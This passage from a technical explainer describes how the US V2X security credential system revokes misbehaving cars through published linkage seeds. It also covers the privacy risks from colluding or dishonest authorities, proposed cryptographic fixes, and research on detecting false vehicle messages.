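
A receiving car uses the two seeds on the list to compute the linkage values in the revoked car's certificates. For each certificate the revoked car could have that week, usually 20, it repeats the LAs' AES encryption with the two seeds to get the two halves of the linkage value, then combines them as the PCA did. For the next week, it hashes each seed once and repeats the process. It can do this without a connection to the authorities. The U.S. Department of Transportation says receivers calculate the values in advance and sort them, so that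 checking an incoming message needs only a quick search.

Checking for revoked cars takes a receiver little computation or storage. For 10,000 revoked cars with 20 certificates each, it performs 400,000 AES encryptions a week and stores 200,000 linkage values, which take up 1.8 megabytes. Finding a value in the list, once sorted, takes about 18 comparisons.

Because the hash can be computed only forward, anyone with the list can link the car's certificates in later weeks but not in earlier ones. Even with an archive of broadcasts from earlier weeks, they cannot use the list to identify the revoked car's broadcasts.

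However, the boundary is the start of the week, not the moment of revocation. The seed for week 30 reveals all the car's certificates for that week. If the MA publishes it on Friday, someone who recorded broadcasts on Monday can pick out the ones from this car. In the example, the false messages on Tuesday and Wednesday become linkable, but so do innocent journeys from earlier in the week.

After that, changing certificates no longer protects a revoked car from being tracked if it keeps broadcasting. Other cars ignore its messages, but revocation itself does not switch off its radio. 5GAA's draft requires providers to make CRLs public, so anyone could download the list, calculate the car's linkage values and recognize it at each roadside receiver it passes. The tracking could continue until the car's certificates run out, even if the car were taken off the list, because people could keep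 old copies.

This is worst for an owner whose unit is merely broken. He may not know that other cars now ignore its messages, and he could be traceable for up to three years through a radio that no longer benefits him. A unit that checked the revocation list for its own certificates could stop transmitting, but a faulty or altered unit might not.

### How large the list becomes

The list grows in proportion to the number of revoked cars. Brecht and colleagues put the size of 10,000 entries at about 400 kilobytes, or 40 bytes per car. The two 16-byte seeds take up 32 bytes, and two four-byte LA IDs would account for the other eight. Grouping cars that share a pair of LAs can save some space.

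Listing each certificate individually would take about 25 kilobytes per car, because a three-year stock contains 3,120 certificates and each needs an 8-byte identifier. For 10,000 cars, the list would take about 250 megabytes, more than 600 times the size of the list of seeds.

That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of linkage seeds, because the MA could publish only the current week's certificates. That would take 160 bytes per car, just four times as much as the seeds. But receivers would need a new list every week, and many cars connect too rarely for that. With the seeds, a car that received the list in January can still recognize the revoked car in June.

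Each entry takes only 40 bytes, but the list's guaranteed capacity is 10,000 entries, which would cover one car in 30,000 in a national fleet of 300 million. An entry has to stay on the list until the car's last certificate expires. If every revoked car had a full three-year stock of certificates, a steady rate of about 3,300 revocations a year would fill the list.

To calculate how often linkage values collide, the designers assumed that the authorities would revoke less than 1 percent of cars. At 1 percent, the revocation list would have 3 million entries and take up 120 megabytes. A receiver would also need about 540 megabytes for the linkage values it calculates each week. Many computers today could handle that, but it is 300 times what the design requires a car to store.

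The designers propose that a car short of storage keep the 10,000 entries most relevant to it. Each entry could have a tag showing the revoked car's location, how serious its misbehavior was, or whether its private keys had become public. A car in Florida, for example, has little use for an entry about a car in Oregon. But location tags would reveal something about where revoked cars are, and the preliminary CRL format in the 2016 edition of IEEE 1609.2 had no clear way to express priorities.

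The MA can also leave a car off the list. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that policy may allow this when the car's certificates are about to expire. The European system relies entirely on expiration, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). Its authorities refuse new certificates to a car on their blocklist and wait for the old ones to run out. European receivers therefore need no list of revoked cars, and the authorities have no seeds to publish, but a misbehaving car remains trusted until its last certificate expires.

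### Getting the list to cars

A car can download the CRL from its RA or from a distribution center, which may also serve devices registered with other RAs. The design also includes broadcasts from roadside units or by satellite radio, and envisages cars passing the list to one another as they meet, so that only a few have to get it from the authorities. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation by Haas, Hu and Laberteaux (2011) in which a single roadside unit could supply the Zurich area within a few hours.

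That result depends on the size of the list. Over a 6-megabit-per-second radio channel with no other traffic, 400 kilobytes takes about half a second to send. A 120-megabyte list would take 160 seconds, much longer than two cars passing in opposite directions stay in range, so they would have to exchange it in pieces. Safety messages also need the radio spectrum, and the designers list how best to use its limited capacity as an open question. The 2022 survey also treats efficient distribution as unsolved, and suggests that the SCMS leaves distribution to each deployment because it depends on the number of vehicles.

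Cars may also have to check several revocation lists. Each certificate names the list on which its revocation would appear, and only one signer can revoke a given device, so someone who takes over a signer could falsely revoke only the devices assigned to it. Separate lists also let different authorities manage different fleets and update each list as often as needed. A central store combines the current lists into a single file so that cars don't have to search for each one.

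Revocation therefore takes time at several stages. The MA first needs enough reports to act. 5GAA's draft then allows up to five days to process a revocation request, but calls for processing it as quickly as possible if someone has compromised the car's private key. The revocation list then has to reach other cars. The altered car in the example could keep causing false warnings for a week or more after the first report, and for longer among cars that seldom connect.

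A case involving two providers could take longer. The original design has a single MA for the whole system, but 5GAA's draft allows several. The draft says an MA "should" support revocation requests from other MAs, which is weaker than the "shall" it uses for binding requirements.

### Why a revocation cannot be undone

The design has no way to reverse a revocation. A car on the CRL can return only through "re-bootstrapping", in which a technician wipes the unit, as in a factory reset, and repeats the original enrollment in a secure environment. The car then receives a new enrollment certificate and new pseudonym certificates. 5GAA's draft has the same effect, since it treats a request for new keys after revocation like a first application.

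Taking the enrollment certificate off the RA's blocklist would be simpler, but Brecht and colleagues advise against it. They allow remote renewal in some other situations, if the authorities can verify remotely that the device is intact, but not for a device on the CRL. The car also needs new certificates because its seeds have been published. If the MA only deleted the CRL entry, other cars would trust the old certificates again, but anyone who had kept the list could still link them. The published seeds can't be used to link new certificates from new chains.

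A full reset is sensible anyway for a car that someone has tampered with. But if the MA revoked the car by mistake, the owner has to take it to a workshop and go without working V2X for a period, and their movements may already have been exposed. The number of mistakes depends on how accurately the MA detects misbehavior.

An optional method in 5GAA's draft, Activation Codes for Pseudonym Certificates, might avoid some of this. A car stores certificates that it cannot use until it has a code. The codes come from a binary tree in which each value is the hash of the one above it, and each car has its own place at the bottom. If the authority publishes the value at the top, every car can calculate its code. To lock out one car, the authority instead publishes lower values from which every other car can calculate its code. A tree for 300 million cars would have 29 levels below the top, so excluding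 one car would take 29 published values.

With this method, the authority can lock a car without publishing its linkage seeds, and can later unlock it by releasing a code. But every honest car needs a fresh code for each period, even if it rarely connects. Certificates already unlocked stay usable until they expire, so the CRL would still be useful for urgent cases.

### Safeguards on the MA's requests

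If the PCA and the LAs answered every request from the MA, the MA could use the investigation procedure to track cars. Brecht and colleagues "strongly recommend" that the PCA and the LAs require some proof with each request, such as a digital signature that authorizes it, and limit how many requests they answer and how much information they return. They also recommend that every request be recorded and the records be audited regularly.

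The paper does not specify what limits to set, who should audit the records or what evidence the MA must produce. A signature would prove that a request came from the MA, but not that the MA had a good reason for it. Cars encrypt their reports for the MA alone, so the PCA and the LA cannot check the evidence unless the MA shows it to them.

A limit on requests would also be hard to set. An honest investigation may need to compare 100 certificates in pairs, which takes 4,950 requests, and a limit that high would allow thousands of improper ones. Requiring a report for each certificate in a request would be a tighter rule, because it would stop the MA from asking about certificates it had merely collected on the road.

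The LA's log would be especially useful to an auditor. The PCA sees certificates that look unrelated, but the LA can see when repeated queries concern the same chain of seeds. It could therefore notice unusual interest in one car without knowing which car it is.

In its training module, the U.S. Department of Transportation says that the authorities are to interact through standardized, auditable processes, but that these "are not complete", although the principles are well understood. 5GAA's draft, from more than four years later, supplies some of the rules. The MA may process a report only if the reporter's signature is valid and the relevant CRL is available, which lets it exclude reporters who have been revoked. The draft also lets more parties start a revocation. Besides the MA and the subscriber, a court can order one, and certificate authorities must accept requests from authorized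 parties such as a representative of the federal transportation department.

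## What a dishonest authority, or two that collude, can learn

Brecht and colleagues claim that no single component of the SCMS can track a car, and that at least two would have to collude. They assume an insider who also has recordings of cars' broadcasts, because linking two certificates reveals a journey only to someone who knows where the car used each one. The claim largely holds for the records each authority keeps, but it is weaker for the MA, which can query the other authorities and keep their answers.

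### Which authorities must stay apart

Under the design's general rule, one organization may not run two components if their combined records would let an insider work out which pseudonym certificates belong to a device. The table lists the pairs that Brecht and colleagues keep apart. They state the result for the first three pairs, and the results for the rest are inferences from the records and messages each authority handles.

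| Pair | What the two could work out together | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| PCA and RA | The enrollment certificate behind every pseudonym certificate | The owner's name |
| PCA and either LA | All the certificates that belong to one device | The enrollment certificate |
| First LA and second LA | All the linkage values of every device, and so which recorded broadcasts came from the same car | The enrollment certificate |
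| Proxy and RA | The network address from which each car connects | The contents of the certificates |
| Proxy and MA | The network address behind a misbehavior report, unless the RA has mixed it with many others | Anything about cars that send no reports |
| MA and RA | The enrollment certificate of each car that sends a report and, if the PCA supplies the request hash, of each car that a report accuses | Certificates that appear in no report |
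| MA and either LA | Full details of which certificates share a chain of seeds, where an honest LA would answer only yes or no | Halves that the PCA refuses to supply |
| MA and PCA | The encrypted halves for any certificate, and so an unlimited supply of questions for an LA | The LA's answers |

The PCA and the RA are the most dangerous pair. Just by matching the request hashes they both store, they can trace certificates across the whole fleet to enrollment certificates.

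The two LAs would need to do a little more work. Each has a chain of seeds for every car, but only the RA's records show which of the first LA's chains goes with which of the second's. With 300 million cars and 20 certificates a week, each LA has 6 billion halves for any given week. To find the chains behind a recorded certificate, the LAs could combine its linkage value with each of the first LA's halves and look for the result among the second LA's halves with the same certificate number. The true pair would match, and the chance that any false pair also matched is about one in 2,600, because there are 4.7 × 10²¹ possible linkage values. One server could do the 6 billion lookups, and after a single match the LAs could calculate all of that car's certificates.

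The rules allow one organization to run the RA and one LA. The RA knows the car and the LA knows one half of each linkage value, but the other half stays hidden from both because the other LA encrypts it for the PCA. The rules cover only pseudonym certificates. Brecht and colleagues require no separation for other types, such as those of roadside units.

The two authorities' records can be combined even if the authorities don't collude. An intruder might break into both, a court might order both to hand over data, or one operator might buy the other. In *Guarding the Guards*, Brorsson, Stankovski and Hell (2019) call reliance on non-collusion a weak safeguard because drivers would see no sign that it had failed. If a single provider runs every component, only its internal controls keep the records separate.

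### How far back the two LAs can link

The seeds that the MA publishes for a revoked car reveal only its later certificates, because nobody can feasibly run the hash backward. Each LA, however, stores the initial seed of every chain and can hash forward from it to any week, including those before the revocation.

Suppose the MA revokes a car in week 100 of a three-year stock of certificates. Anyone with the CRL can calculate the linkage values of the 1,140 certificates for weeks 100 to 156. The two LAs together can calculate all 3,120, including the 1,980 from the first 99 weeks. They can do the same for a car that nobody has accused. The limit on linking backward therefore restricts the public and the MA, which receives only the current seeds, but not two LAs that cooperate.

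An LA that deleted its old seeds and pre-linkage values could still recover them by decrypting the linkage chain identifiers that the RA sends back. To make values from past weeks unrecoverable, the LA would have to periodically give the RA a new identifier made from a later seed, and the RA would have to destroy the old one. This would barely affect revocation, since the authorities have no reason to revoke expired certificates, but it would make old reports harder to investigate.

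### How the MA could learn about innocent cars

In 2017, Chen, Chang and colleagues argued in *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority* that a dishonest MA can link certificates without an accomplice, which the SCMS was designed to prevent. They analyzed the 2013 design, which did not say how the MA should count accusations against cars that keep changing certificates. They therefore assumed a simple rule, under which the MA revokes a car once a set number of different cars have accused it.

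The MA can draw the reports it receives as a graph, with a dot for each certificate and an arrow from each accuser to the certificate it accuses. A car may appear as several dots, so counting accusers requires first merging the dots that belong to the same car. An LA has the records to do this.

The leak is in the LA's reply. If the LA returns the merged graph with each car labeled by its linkage seed, the MA gets the count it needs, but also a seed for every accuser and every wrongly accused car. With the matching seeds from the second LA, the MA could calculate those cars' certificates for all later weeks. An MA would learn this much by following the procedure exactly and keeping the answers.

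The 2018 design leaks less, because the LA answers only yes or no and releases no seeds until the MA revokes a car. But an MA that asked about enough pairs could still build the merged graph. Suppose an honest car uses different certificates to report one faulty car near its owner's home on Monday and another near a clinic on Wednesday. If the LA confirms that both reports came from the same car, the MA has linked two of the driver's journeys.

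An MA willing to break the rules could go further by adding false accusations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the threshold is three accusations and the target has one. The MA adds two false accusations to the graph, the target reaches the threshold, and the LA releases the seed needed to revoke it. The MA can repeat this as often as it likes, and a few extra revocations would hardly affect the system.

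The attack works because the LA never sees the evidence. If the LA required the signed report behind each arrow, the MA would need real cars to sign false reports, so it would have to own some or find accomplices. The LAs could also check that each seed they release appears on the next CRL. That would catch an MA that collected seeds for private use, but not one willing to revoke its target publicly.

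Brorsson and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves drivers having to trust one authority instead of several. This slightly overstates the result, since the MA still needs answers from the PCA and the LAs, and it learns links between certificates rather than the identity of a car. But the PCA and the LAs do little to restrain the MA, because they answer every question without seeing the evidence.

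### What it costs to hide the answers

Chen and colleagues propose to limit what the LA returns, first by relabeling the merged graph. For every query, the LA gives each car a new random number and shuffles the order. The MA runs its detection method on this graph and then asks for the seed of, say, car 2. Before releasing the seed, the LA can check that car 2 had enough accusers.

Relabeling fails against an MA that invents accusations, because the MA can add arrows in an unusual pattern, find that pattern in the returned graph, and so recognize the cars around it. The second step therefore moves the counting to the LA, which returns only a table of random numbers, each with a count of accusations. The MA could still add one accusation, repeat the query, and see which count rose by one.

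The third step is to add random noise to the counts, using a method called differential privacy. It ensures that adding or removing one record, in this case one accusation, barely changes the probability of any given answer. For two sets of records D₁ and D₂ that differ in one accusation, and any set of answers S, the noisy process A must satisfy

Pr[A(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) in S]

The number ε is called the privacy budget. One accusation can make an answer at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. The LA draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Since one accusation changes a count by one, the average size of the noise is 1/ε, or 10 accusations at ε = 0.1.

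Chen and colleagues used SUMO, a road traffic simulator, to test whether detection would still work despite this. They simulated three weeks in a town of 10,000 people, with 14,337 vehicles making 66,234 trips. They made 716 of the vehicles (5 percent) malicious. Each malicious vehicle misbehaved with a probability of 1 percent, each neighbor noticed with a probability of 1 percent, and honest vehicles made a false accusation one time in 100,000. The simulation produced 248 accusations, 11 of them false. The MA revoked at a threshold of 10.

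The table gives some of their false positive rates. The last two columns are calculated from the Laplace distribution.

| Privacy budget ε | Average size of noise | False positives in the simulation | Chance that a car with 1 accusation reaches 10 | Chance that a car with 12 accusations falls below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 32.66% | 20% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.03% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.61% | 0.6% | 18% |
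| 1.0 | 1 | 0.00% | 0.006% | 7% |

The paper also reports a true positive rate of 100 percent at every setting, which is hard to interpret. It defines this rate as the share of revocations that were correct, but that share cannot be 100 percent if some revocations were false. If the rate means the share of guilty cars caught, it is based on very few cars. With 237 correct accusations spread over 716 malicious cars, at most 23 of them could have reached the threshold. The false positive rates are all whole multiples of 1/248, so they seem to count accusations rather than cars. The simulation suggests that false revocations become rare as ε approaches 1, but it provides little evidence of how many guilty cars would escape revocation because of the noise. The calculated figures suggest that cars near the threshold would often escape, at least until more reports came in.

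Privacy loss also adds up across queries. If the MA made one query a week at ε = 1 for three years, the total ε would be 156, and the guarantee would be meaningless. Chen and colleagues argue that the real leak is slower than this worst case because the accusations change, old certificates expire and only the MA makes queries.

The LA would also discard accusations from cars that accuse others unusually often. In a second experiment, with a threshold of five, 71 vehicles colluded to get honest cars revoked. The filter caught all of them when they accused at least one in 100 of the vehicles they met. When they acted alone and accused one in 1,000, it caught about 85 percent. When they accused one in 100,000, it caught between 0 and 23 percent, depending on how many worked together on each accusation.

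This protects the fleet from mass revocation, since attackers who make few accusations can do little damage, but it protects a single targeted driver much less. An MA that wants a particular car's seeds needs only enough false accusations to cross the threshold, each from a different car, and none of those accusers would stand out. The noise doesn't prevent this, because it protects the table of counts and not the seed that the LA releases afterward. The proposal also gives a dishonest LA a new power to shield or frame a car by misreporting its count.

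### Two attacks that grow with the fleet

One authority might also get around the separation by guessing another's secrets. *Privacy-preserving certificate linkage/revocation in VANETs without Linkage Authorities*, a 2018 paper by Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues, describes two "birthday attacks" on the revocation process. (VANETs are networks of communicating vehicles.) Both attacks become easier as the system issues and revokes more certificates.

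A birthday attack is fast because it has many targets. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but probably no one shares yours. Similarly, an attacker who would accept any one of a million secrets needs about a millionth as many guesses as one who wants a particular secret.

Every CRL entry in the SCMS includes seeds, so an attacker can guess a 128-bit seed, hash it once and compare the result with all the published seeds from one LA. A match would probably reveal a revoked car's seed for the week before its revocation. Finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses if the list has one car, but about 2¹¹⁵ if it has 10,000. To link anything, the attacker would also need the other LA's seed for the same car.

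The other place is the calculation of the halves. In any week, an LA makes the first half for every car by encrypting the same input under that car's seed. An attacker with a large stock of halves, such as the PCA, could encrypt that input under a guessed seed and compare the result with all of them. It could confirm a match by calculating the car's other 19 halves for that week. Across 300 million cars and 156 weeks, there are about 47 billion seeds that a guess could match, so finding one would take roughly 2⁹²·⁵ guesses. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 230 years, and it would expose a random car.

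On these figures neither attack is practical, but both reduce the safety margin that 128-bit seeds were meant to provide. The usual remedy is to include a different string in each calculation, such as a number for the chain and the week. An attacker can then test each guess against only one seed, however many exist, and the extra input adds almost no computation. Simplicio and colleagues report that their own fix stops security from declining as the numbers grow.

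They also propose temporary revocation, for example to follow a stolen car or help a kidnapping victim. In the original design, the seed for one week yields the seeds for all later weeks, so the MA cannot expose a car for a single week. If the LAs instead derived a separate key from each week's seed and made that week's halves from the key, publishing the key would expose only that week. This would also help the owner of a car revoked by mistake, but it would make the system more useful for surveillance, because the authorities could follow a car for a week without permanently revoking it.

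### Replacing the LAs with encryption

Simplicio and colleagues then remove the LAs altogether. A US patent, *Cryptographic methods and systems for managing digital certificates with linkage values* (2023), appears to describe the same approach. In the patent, a "first entity" and a "second entity", which correspond to the RA and the PCA, do the LAs' work.

The method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The PCA prepares its halves, encrypts them so that only it can read them, and gives them to the RA. For each certificate, the RA chooses one of these halves and combines it, still encrypted, with a half of its own. It sends the result to the PCA, which decrypts it and puts the combined value in the certificate.

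Suppose the values run from 0 to 99 and are added together, with sums wrapping around at 100. The PCA has supplied two encrypted halves, 40 for one car and 12 for another. The RA adds its own 25 to the encrypted 40, and the PCA decrypts the sum, 65. The PCA cannot tell whether this is 40 + 25 or 12 + 53, so it doesn't know which of its two series the certificate belongs to. The RA knows the car and the 25 but never sees the 40 or the 65.

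According to Simplicio and colleagues, removing the LAs makes the system cheaper to build and eliminates a potential point of failure or collusion. The list of dangerous pairs supports their point about collusion. In the original design, four pairs could link certificates from their records alone: the PCA with the RA, the PCA with either LA, and the two LAs with each other. Without LAs, the only remaining pair is the PCA and the RA, which could already link everything.

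The drawback is that the RA takes over work previously done by a body that did not know the car's identity. In the patent's procedure, the first entity, here the RA, looks up the chain when the authorities revoke a certificate. The RA knows each car's enrollment certificate, so it would know which car the request concerned. If it also answered the MA's earlier questions about which certificates belong to the same car, it would learn which cars were under suspicion and could warn an owner or obstruct the case.

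### Halves that do not match the seeds

An authority can also cheat to protect a car from revocation. The PCA combines whatever halves it receives and cannot tell whether an LA derived them from a seed. If an LA supplied random numbers for one car, the car's certificates would work normally. But when the MA published the car's seeds, receivers would calculate linkage values that matched none of its certificates, and they would keep trusting it.

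An LA would find it hard to do this for a chosen car without the RA's help, because it doesn't know which chain belongs to which car. It could still sabotage chains at random. The risk is greater in the design without LAs, because the RA supplies half of each value and knows which car the value is for.

The patent includes two checks. In the first, the PCA examines requests in groups. For each group, the RA gives it an unordered list of the encrypted halves used and a value computed from the RA's own halves, such as their total if the halves combine by addition. The PCA can then confirm that the combined values add up to that total plus the total of the listed halves, without learning which half went into which certificate. Larger groups hide this better. The check catches an RA whose requests don't match what it declared, but it doesn't by itself prove that the RA derived its halves from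 a seed.

The second check comes at revocation, before the authorities publish the seeds. They confirm that the seeds reproduce the linkage value in the reported certificate, and raise an error if not. The MA could make the same check in the original SCMS, but by then the car may have three years' worth of certificates that the seeds cannot revoke, and the MA would have to list them one by one.

Testing some chains in advance would be a stronger safeguard. An LA could prepare more chains than the system needs, let an auditor open a random selection and their seeds, and then use the rest. Cryptographers call this "cut and choose". It would expose an LA that often cheated, but probably not one that tampered with a single chain.

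### Schemes that lead to an identity

The SCMS reveals which certificates belong to the same car without identifying the car. Two other schemes let several authorities jointly trace a certificate to a vehicle, for example after a hit-and-run accident.

In 2010, Schaub, Kargl and colleagues proposed, in *V-tokens for Conditional Pseudonymity in VANETs*, to encrypt the vehicle's identity and put it inside the certificate. The encrypted part, called a V-token, contains the vehicle's identity, the identity of the authority that registered it and a random number that makes each of the vehicle's tokens look different. Nobody keeps a register of which certificate belongs to whom, so no such register can leak.

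The registering authority must confirm that the token contains the right identity without being able to recognize the token later. The car therefore makes a batch of tokens and "blinds" them, disguising them mathematically in a way that still lets the authority sign them. The authority picks at least half of the batch at random and has the car reveal their contents. If those are all correct, it signs the rest without seeing their contents. The car then removes the disguise and anonymously exchanges each signed token for a certificate from a different body.

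Schaub and colleagues call the remaining chance of cheating negligible, which is true for a car that falsifies many tokens. If the authority opens half of a large batch, the chance that ten false tokens all go unopened is about one in 1,000. But a driver needs only one false token to send an untraceable message, and that token goes unopened half the time. Opening 90 percent of the batch would reduce that chance to one in ten, but the car would have to prepare ten tokens for every one it kept.

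To identify a vehicle, the police take the token from a recorded certificate and send it to a judge with their evidence. If the judge agrees, he applies his share of the decryption key and signs the evidence. A data protection agency then applies its share. The police apply the last share, so only they see the identity. All three must cooperate, and the driver's other certificates remain unlinkable. However, the same key opens every token, so anyone who obtained all three shares through a leak could identify the car behind any recorded certificate.

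Bißmeyer, Petit and Bayarou, in *CoPRA* (2013), used stored records instead. When a car gets a certificate, the PCA creates a random reference number and stores it with the certificate. A long-term certificate authority stores the same number with the car's long-term identity. To trace a certificate, an investigator gets the number from the PCA, encrypted so that only the long-term authority can read it, and takes it to that authority, which can match it to the car's identity.

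A police force with the right permission gets a car's long-term identity, and policy can require a data protection agency to approve the request first. An authority that investigates misbehavior gets only a temporary code, which is the same for all of a car's certificates until the code expires. This lets the authority count offenses by one car without learning which car it is.

The PCA also receives the report behind each request, including signed messages that place the car at the scene, and checks this evidence before it answers. The SCMS design does not specify this step. But Bißmeyer and colleagues acknowledge three ways to defeat the scheme: the PCA and the long-term authority could pool their databases, the investigator could collude with the data protection agency and the PCA, or the investigator and the agency could enlist a car to report events that never happened.

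V-tokens add at least 61 bytes to each certificate, which would lengthen the 117-byte certificate that NHTSA assumed by about half. CoPRA adds nothing to the certificate and at least 8 bytes to the authorities' records. In a test on a quad-core 2.7-gigahertz computer, CoPRA handled about 250 requests a minute. That is ample for investigations, but it would also let one machine process 360,000 requests a day. Only the rules and the authorities' willingness to refuse requests would then prevent mass identification.

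Brorsson and colleagues want to make it impossible for authorities to identify a car secretly. Each certificate comes with an encrypted identity, and the car splits the decryption key among the cars around it. To learn the identity, an authority must request the pieces on a public bulletin board. Honest cars answer only these public requests, so anyone can see how often the authorities use this power. The authority also holds one essential piece, so cars cannot identify each other. The scheme is a first sketch, and they did not simulate it. A group of colluding cars could give the pieces only to one another and then refuse to hand them over. Nothing guarantees that cars will keep the pieces, or that they will eventually delete them.

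### What a quantum computer would change

The separation rules assume that encryption hides one authority's data from another that stores or forwards it. A large quantum computer would break any of that encryption that relies on elliptic curves, and the RA would gain the most.

The RA stores the linkage chain identifiers, which are encrypted initial seeds, for every car it serves. If that encryption uses elliptic curves, as the car's own keys do, an RA with a quantum computer could recover both initial seeds. It could then calculate all the car's past and future linkage values, and it already knows the car's enrollment certificate. It would not need an accomplice or an archive of old replies, because it has to keep the identifiers to continue issuing certificates.

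The linkage values are less exposed to quantum attack because they depend on AES and SHA-256. The best known quantum method for guessing a 128-bit seed would still take about 2⁶⁴ steps, mostly in sequence. Protecting linkage therefore mainly requires changing how the authorities encrypt the seeds and halves that pass through the RA. Post-quantum encryption makes these messages longer, but they travel between servers and don't use radio bandwidth.

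Butterfly keys are a harder problem, because many post-quantum signature methods have no equally simple equivalent to adding points on a curve. The 2026 proposal for hybrid certificates encrypts public keys with a kind of encryption that could also protect the halves and the chain identifiers. A complete replacement would have to protect these too, because otherwise the RA could still link a car's certificates through the linkage values, even if the new scheme hid the keys well.

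Cars already on the road would also need the new methods. Brecht and colleagues expect these cars to receive new firmware, ideally by radio, and then request new enrollment certificates. Each car would also have to recognize a new root authority, which the design handles through a small group of "electors" that vote on which roots devices should trust. Each elector can use a different signature method, so the group can still work if one method is broken. These changes would not protect old data, because an RA that kept copies of the old chain identifiers could still link past journeys if someone had recorded the broadcasts.

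## How accurately misbehavior can be detected

Splitting the records protects honest drivers only if the MA revokes the right cars. How often it would revoke an honest car by mistake depends on two stages of detection. Cars first check the messages they receive, and the MA then compares the reports those cars send. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) calls these stages local and global detection, and warns that most algorithms will produce some false accusations and miss some attacks. Most of the published evidence concerns the first stage and comes from simulations.

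### Checks in the car

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describes checks for Europe's counterpart of the basic safety message. The checks come from Secure Cooperative Autonomous systems (SCA), a research project that ran from 2017 to 2020.

| Check | What the receiver compares |
|---|---|
| Range | The claimed position with the farthest distance the radio can reach |
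| Position | The claimed position with the map, since a car should be on a road and not inside a building |
| Speed | The claimed speed with a fixed maximum |
| Consistency | Two successive messages, to see whether the change in position fits the speed and heading, and whether the change in speed is physically possible |
| Frequency | The rate of messages with the rate the standard allows |
| Overlap | The positions of two senders, which cannot occupy the same space |
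| Sudden appearance | The sender's first position with the receiver's own, since a car should not first turn up close by |
| Tracking | Each new message with a prediction from earlier ones, using a method called a Kalman filter |

A car at 30 meters a second moves 3 meters between messages sent a tenth of a second apart. If its claimed positions in two consecutive messages are 12 meters apart, it fails a consistency check.

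The altered car that broadcasts a position 3 meters to its left would pass most of these checks. Its claimed position is on a road and within range. Because the shift never changes, its successive positions fit its speed and heading, and the Kalman filter predicts them well. It fails the overlap check only when its false position coincides with a real car that also broadcasts. Otherwise a receiver needs independent evidence to detect the error, such as data from its own camera or radar. *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications* (Henry, 2019) includes messages that contradict the receiver's sensors among those worth reporting. The radio signal's properties can also help, and 5GAA notes that they may be harder to fake than a message's contents.

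Honest cars sometimes fail these checks too. A car that has just switched certificates may look like a new car that appeared from nowhere, and satellite positions are often a few meters off. SCA therefore built a second version of most checks that accounts for the accuracy the sender claims for each value. It returns a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (no sign of a problem) instead of a pass or fail.

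A separate program in the car combines the results and determines whether to report the sender. The simplest version reports a sender as soon as one check falls below a threshold. Another combines the latest result with several earlier ones, so that a single bad reading counts for less. A third treats the sender as untrusted for a period that depends on how serious the failure was, and collects its messages as evidence during that time.

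### What a report contains

The current European format is ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), usually called TS 103 759. It updates ETSI's January 2023 version. In ETSI's message definitions, a report gives the time the car generated it, the location of the last observation, and a section specific to the application whose messages are in question. The car can send the report as plain text, signed, or signed and then encrypted. A signature is valid only if the car's certificate permits signing misbehavior reports.

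An older format, written for the US pilot sites, gives an idea of the evidence such a report can carry. As Henry describes it, a report has up to three blocks of evidence, each with three parts:

- a list of one to ten suspect vehicles, with signed messages and a certificate for each
- one to ten signed messages that the reporter itself was broadcasting at the time
- signed messages from other cars nearby, to support the reporter's account

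Cars save radio capacity by attaching the full certificate to only some of their messages, so the reporter needs to have kept a message that includes it.

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium wants reports to contain enough data for the MA to repeat the car's checks and get the same result. The suspect's signatures prove it sent the messages, but nothing in the older format proves where the reporter was or that the neighbors' messages are true. A radar reading would add useful evidence, but the MA would still have to trust that the reporter hadn't falsified it.

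In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general format for reports and the contents of reports on particular kinds of misbehavior. A common format lets an MA read reports from any make of car, but it doesn't make the detectors that produce them equally reliable.

### Checks by the MA

The MA can compare observations from several cars. In SCA's design, the MA reconstructs what happened from the evidence, considers all reports about the same sender together, and classifies the sender as faulty, malicious or genuine. It then chooses a response based on the type and severity of the misbehavior.

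The MA can sort reports into likely groups before it asks the LAs whether the certificates belong to one car. According to Henry, it can compare reports from the same area or look for distinctive features in the messages. He wrote in 2019 that the rules for deciding whether a set of reports amounts to misbehavior were still undefined.

SCA tested its in-car checks in simulation, on a test bench and on the road, but tested the central stage only in simulation. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium defends this by arguing that a simulator can cover more scenarios and generate large sets of reports for training. But without reports from real traffic, nobody can say how often the central stage would clear an honest car that others had wrongly reported.

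### How researchers simulate misbehavior

To count a detector's mistakes, researchers need to know which messages are false. Each team used to build its own simulation, which made results hard to compare. *VeReMi* (2018) therefore introduced a shared dataset, with a log of messages for every simulated vehicle and a "ground truth" file that records what the attackers did. The dataset covered five ways of falsifying a position.

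*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added more attacks and realistic sensor errors. Its data come from the Framework for Misbehavior Detection (F2MD), which combines a traffic simulator with a radio simulator. F2MD makes chosen cars misbehave, runs detectors in the cars around them, and can pass the detectors' reports to a simulated MA. According to the VeReMi website, the dataset covers about 1.6 square kilometers of Luxembourg City, at rush hour and in a quieter period, and 30 percent of the cars misbehave.

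The Extension's ground truth contains the true values but does not label each message as true or false. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes creating labels by comparing those values with what each car sent.

The newest version, VeReMi NextGen (2026), covers about 10 square kilometers of Ingolstadt, Germany. According to the VeReMi website, it includes city streets and highways, busy and quiet traffic, three driving styles, and 15 attacks by 20 percent of the cars. Detectors are trained on one part of the city and tested on another, so memorizing the streets doesn't improve their scores. Every message has a label, but a message counts as false only if it deviates from the truth by more than a set threshold. Depending on that threshold, a detector might miss the 3-meter shift without lowering its score.

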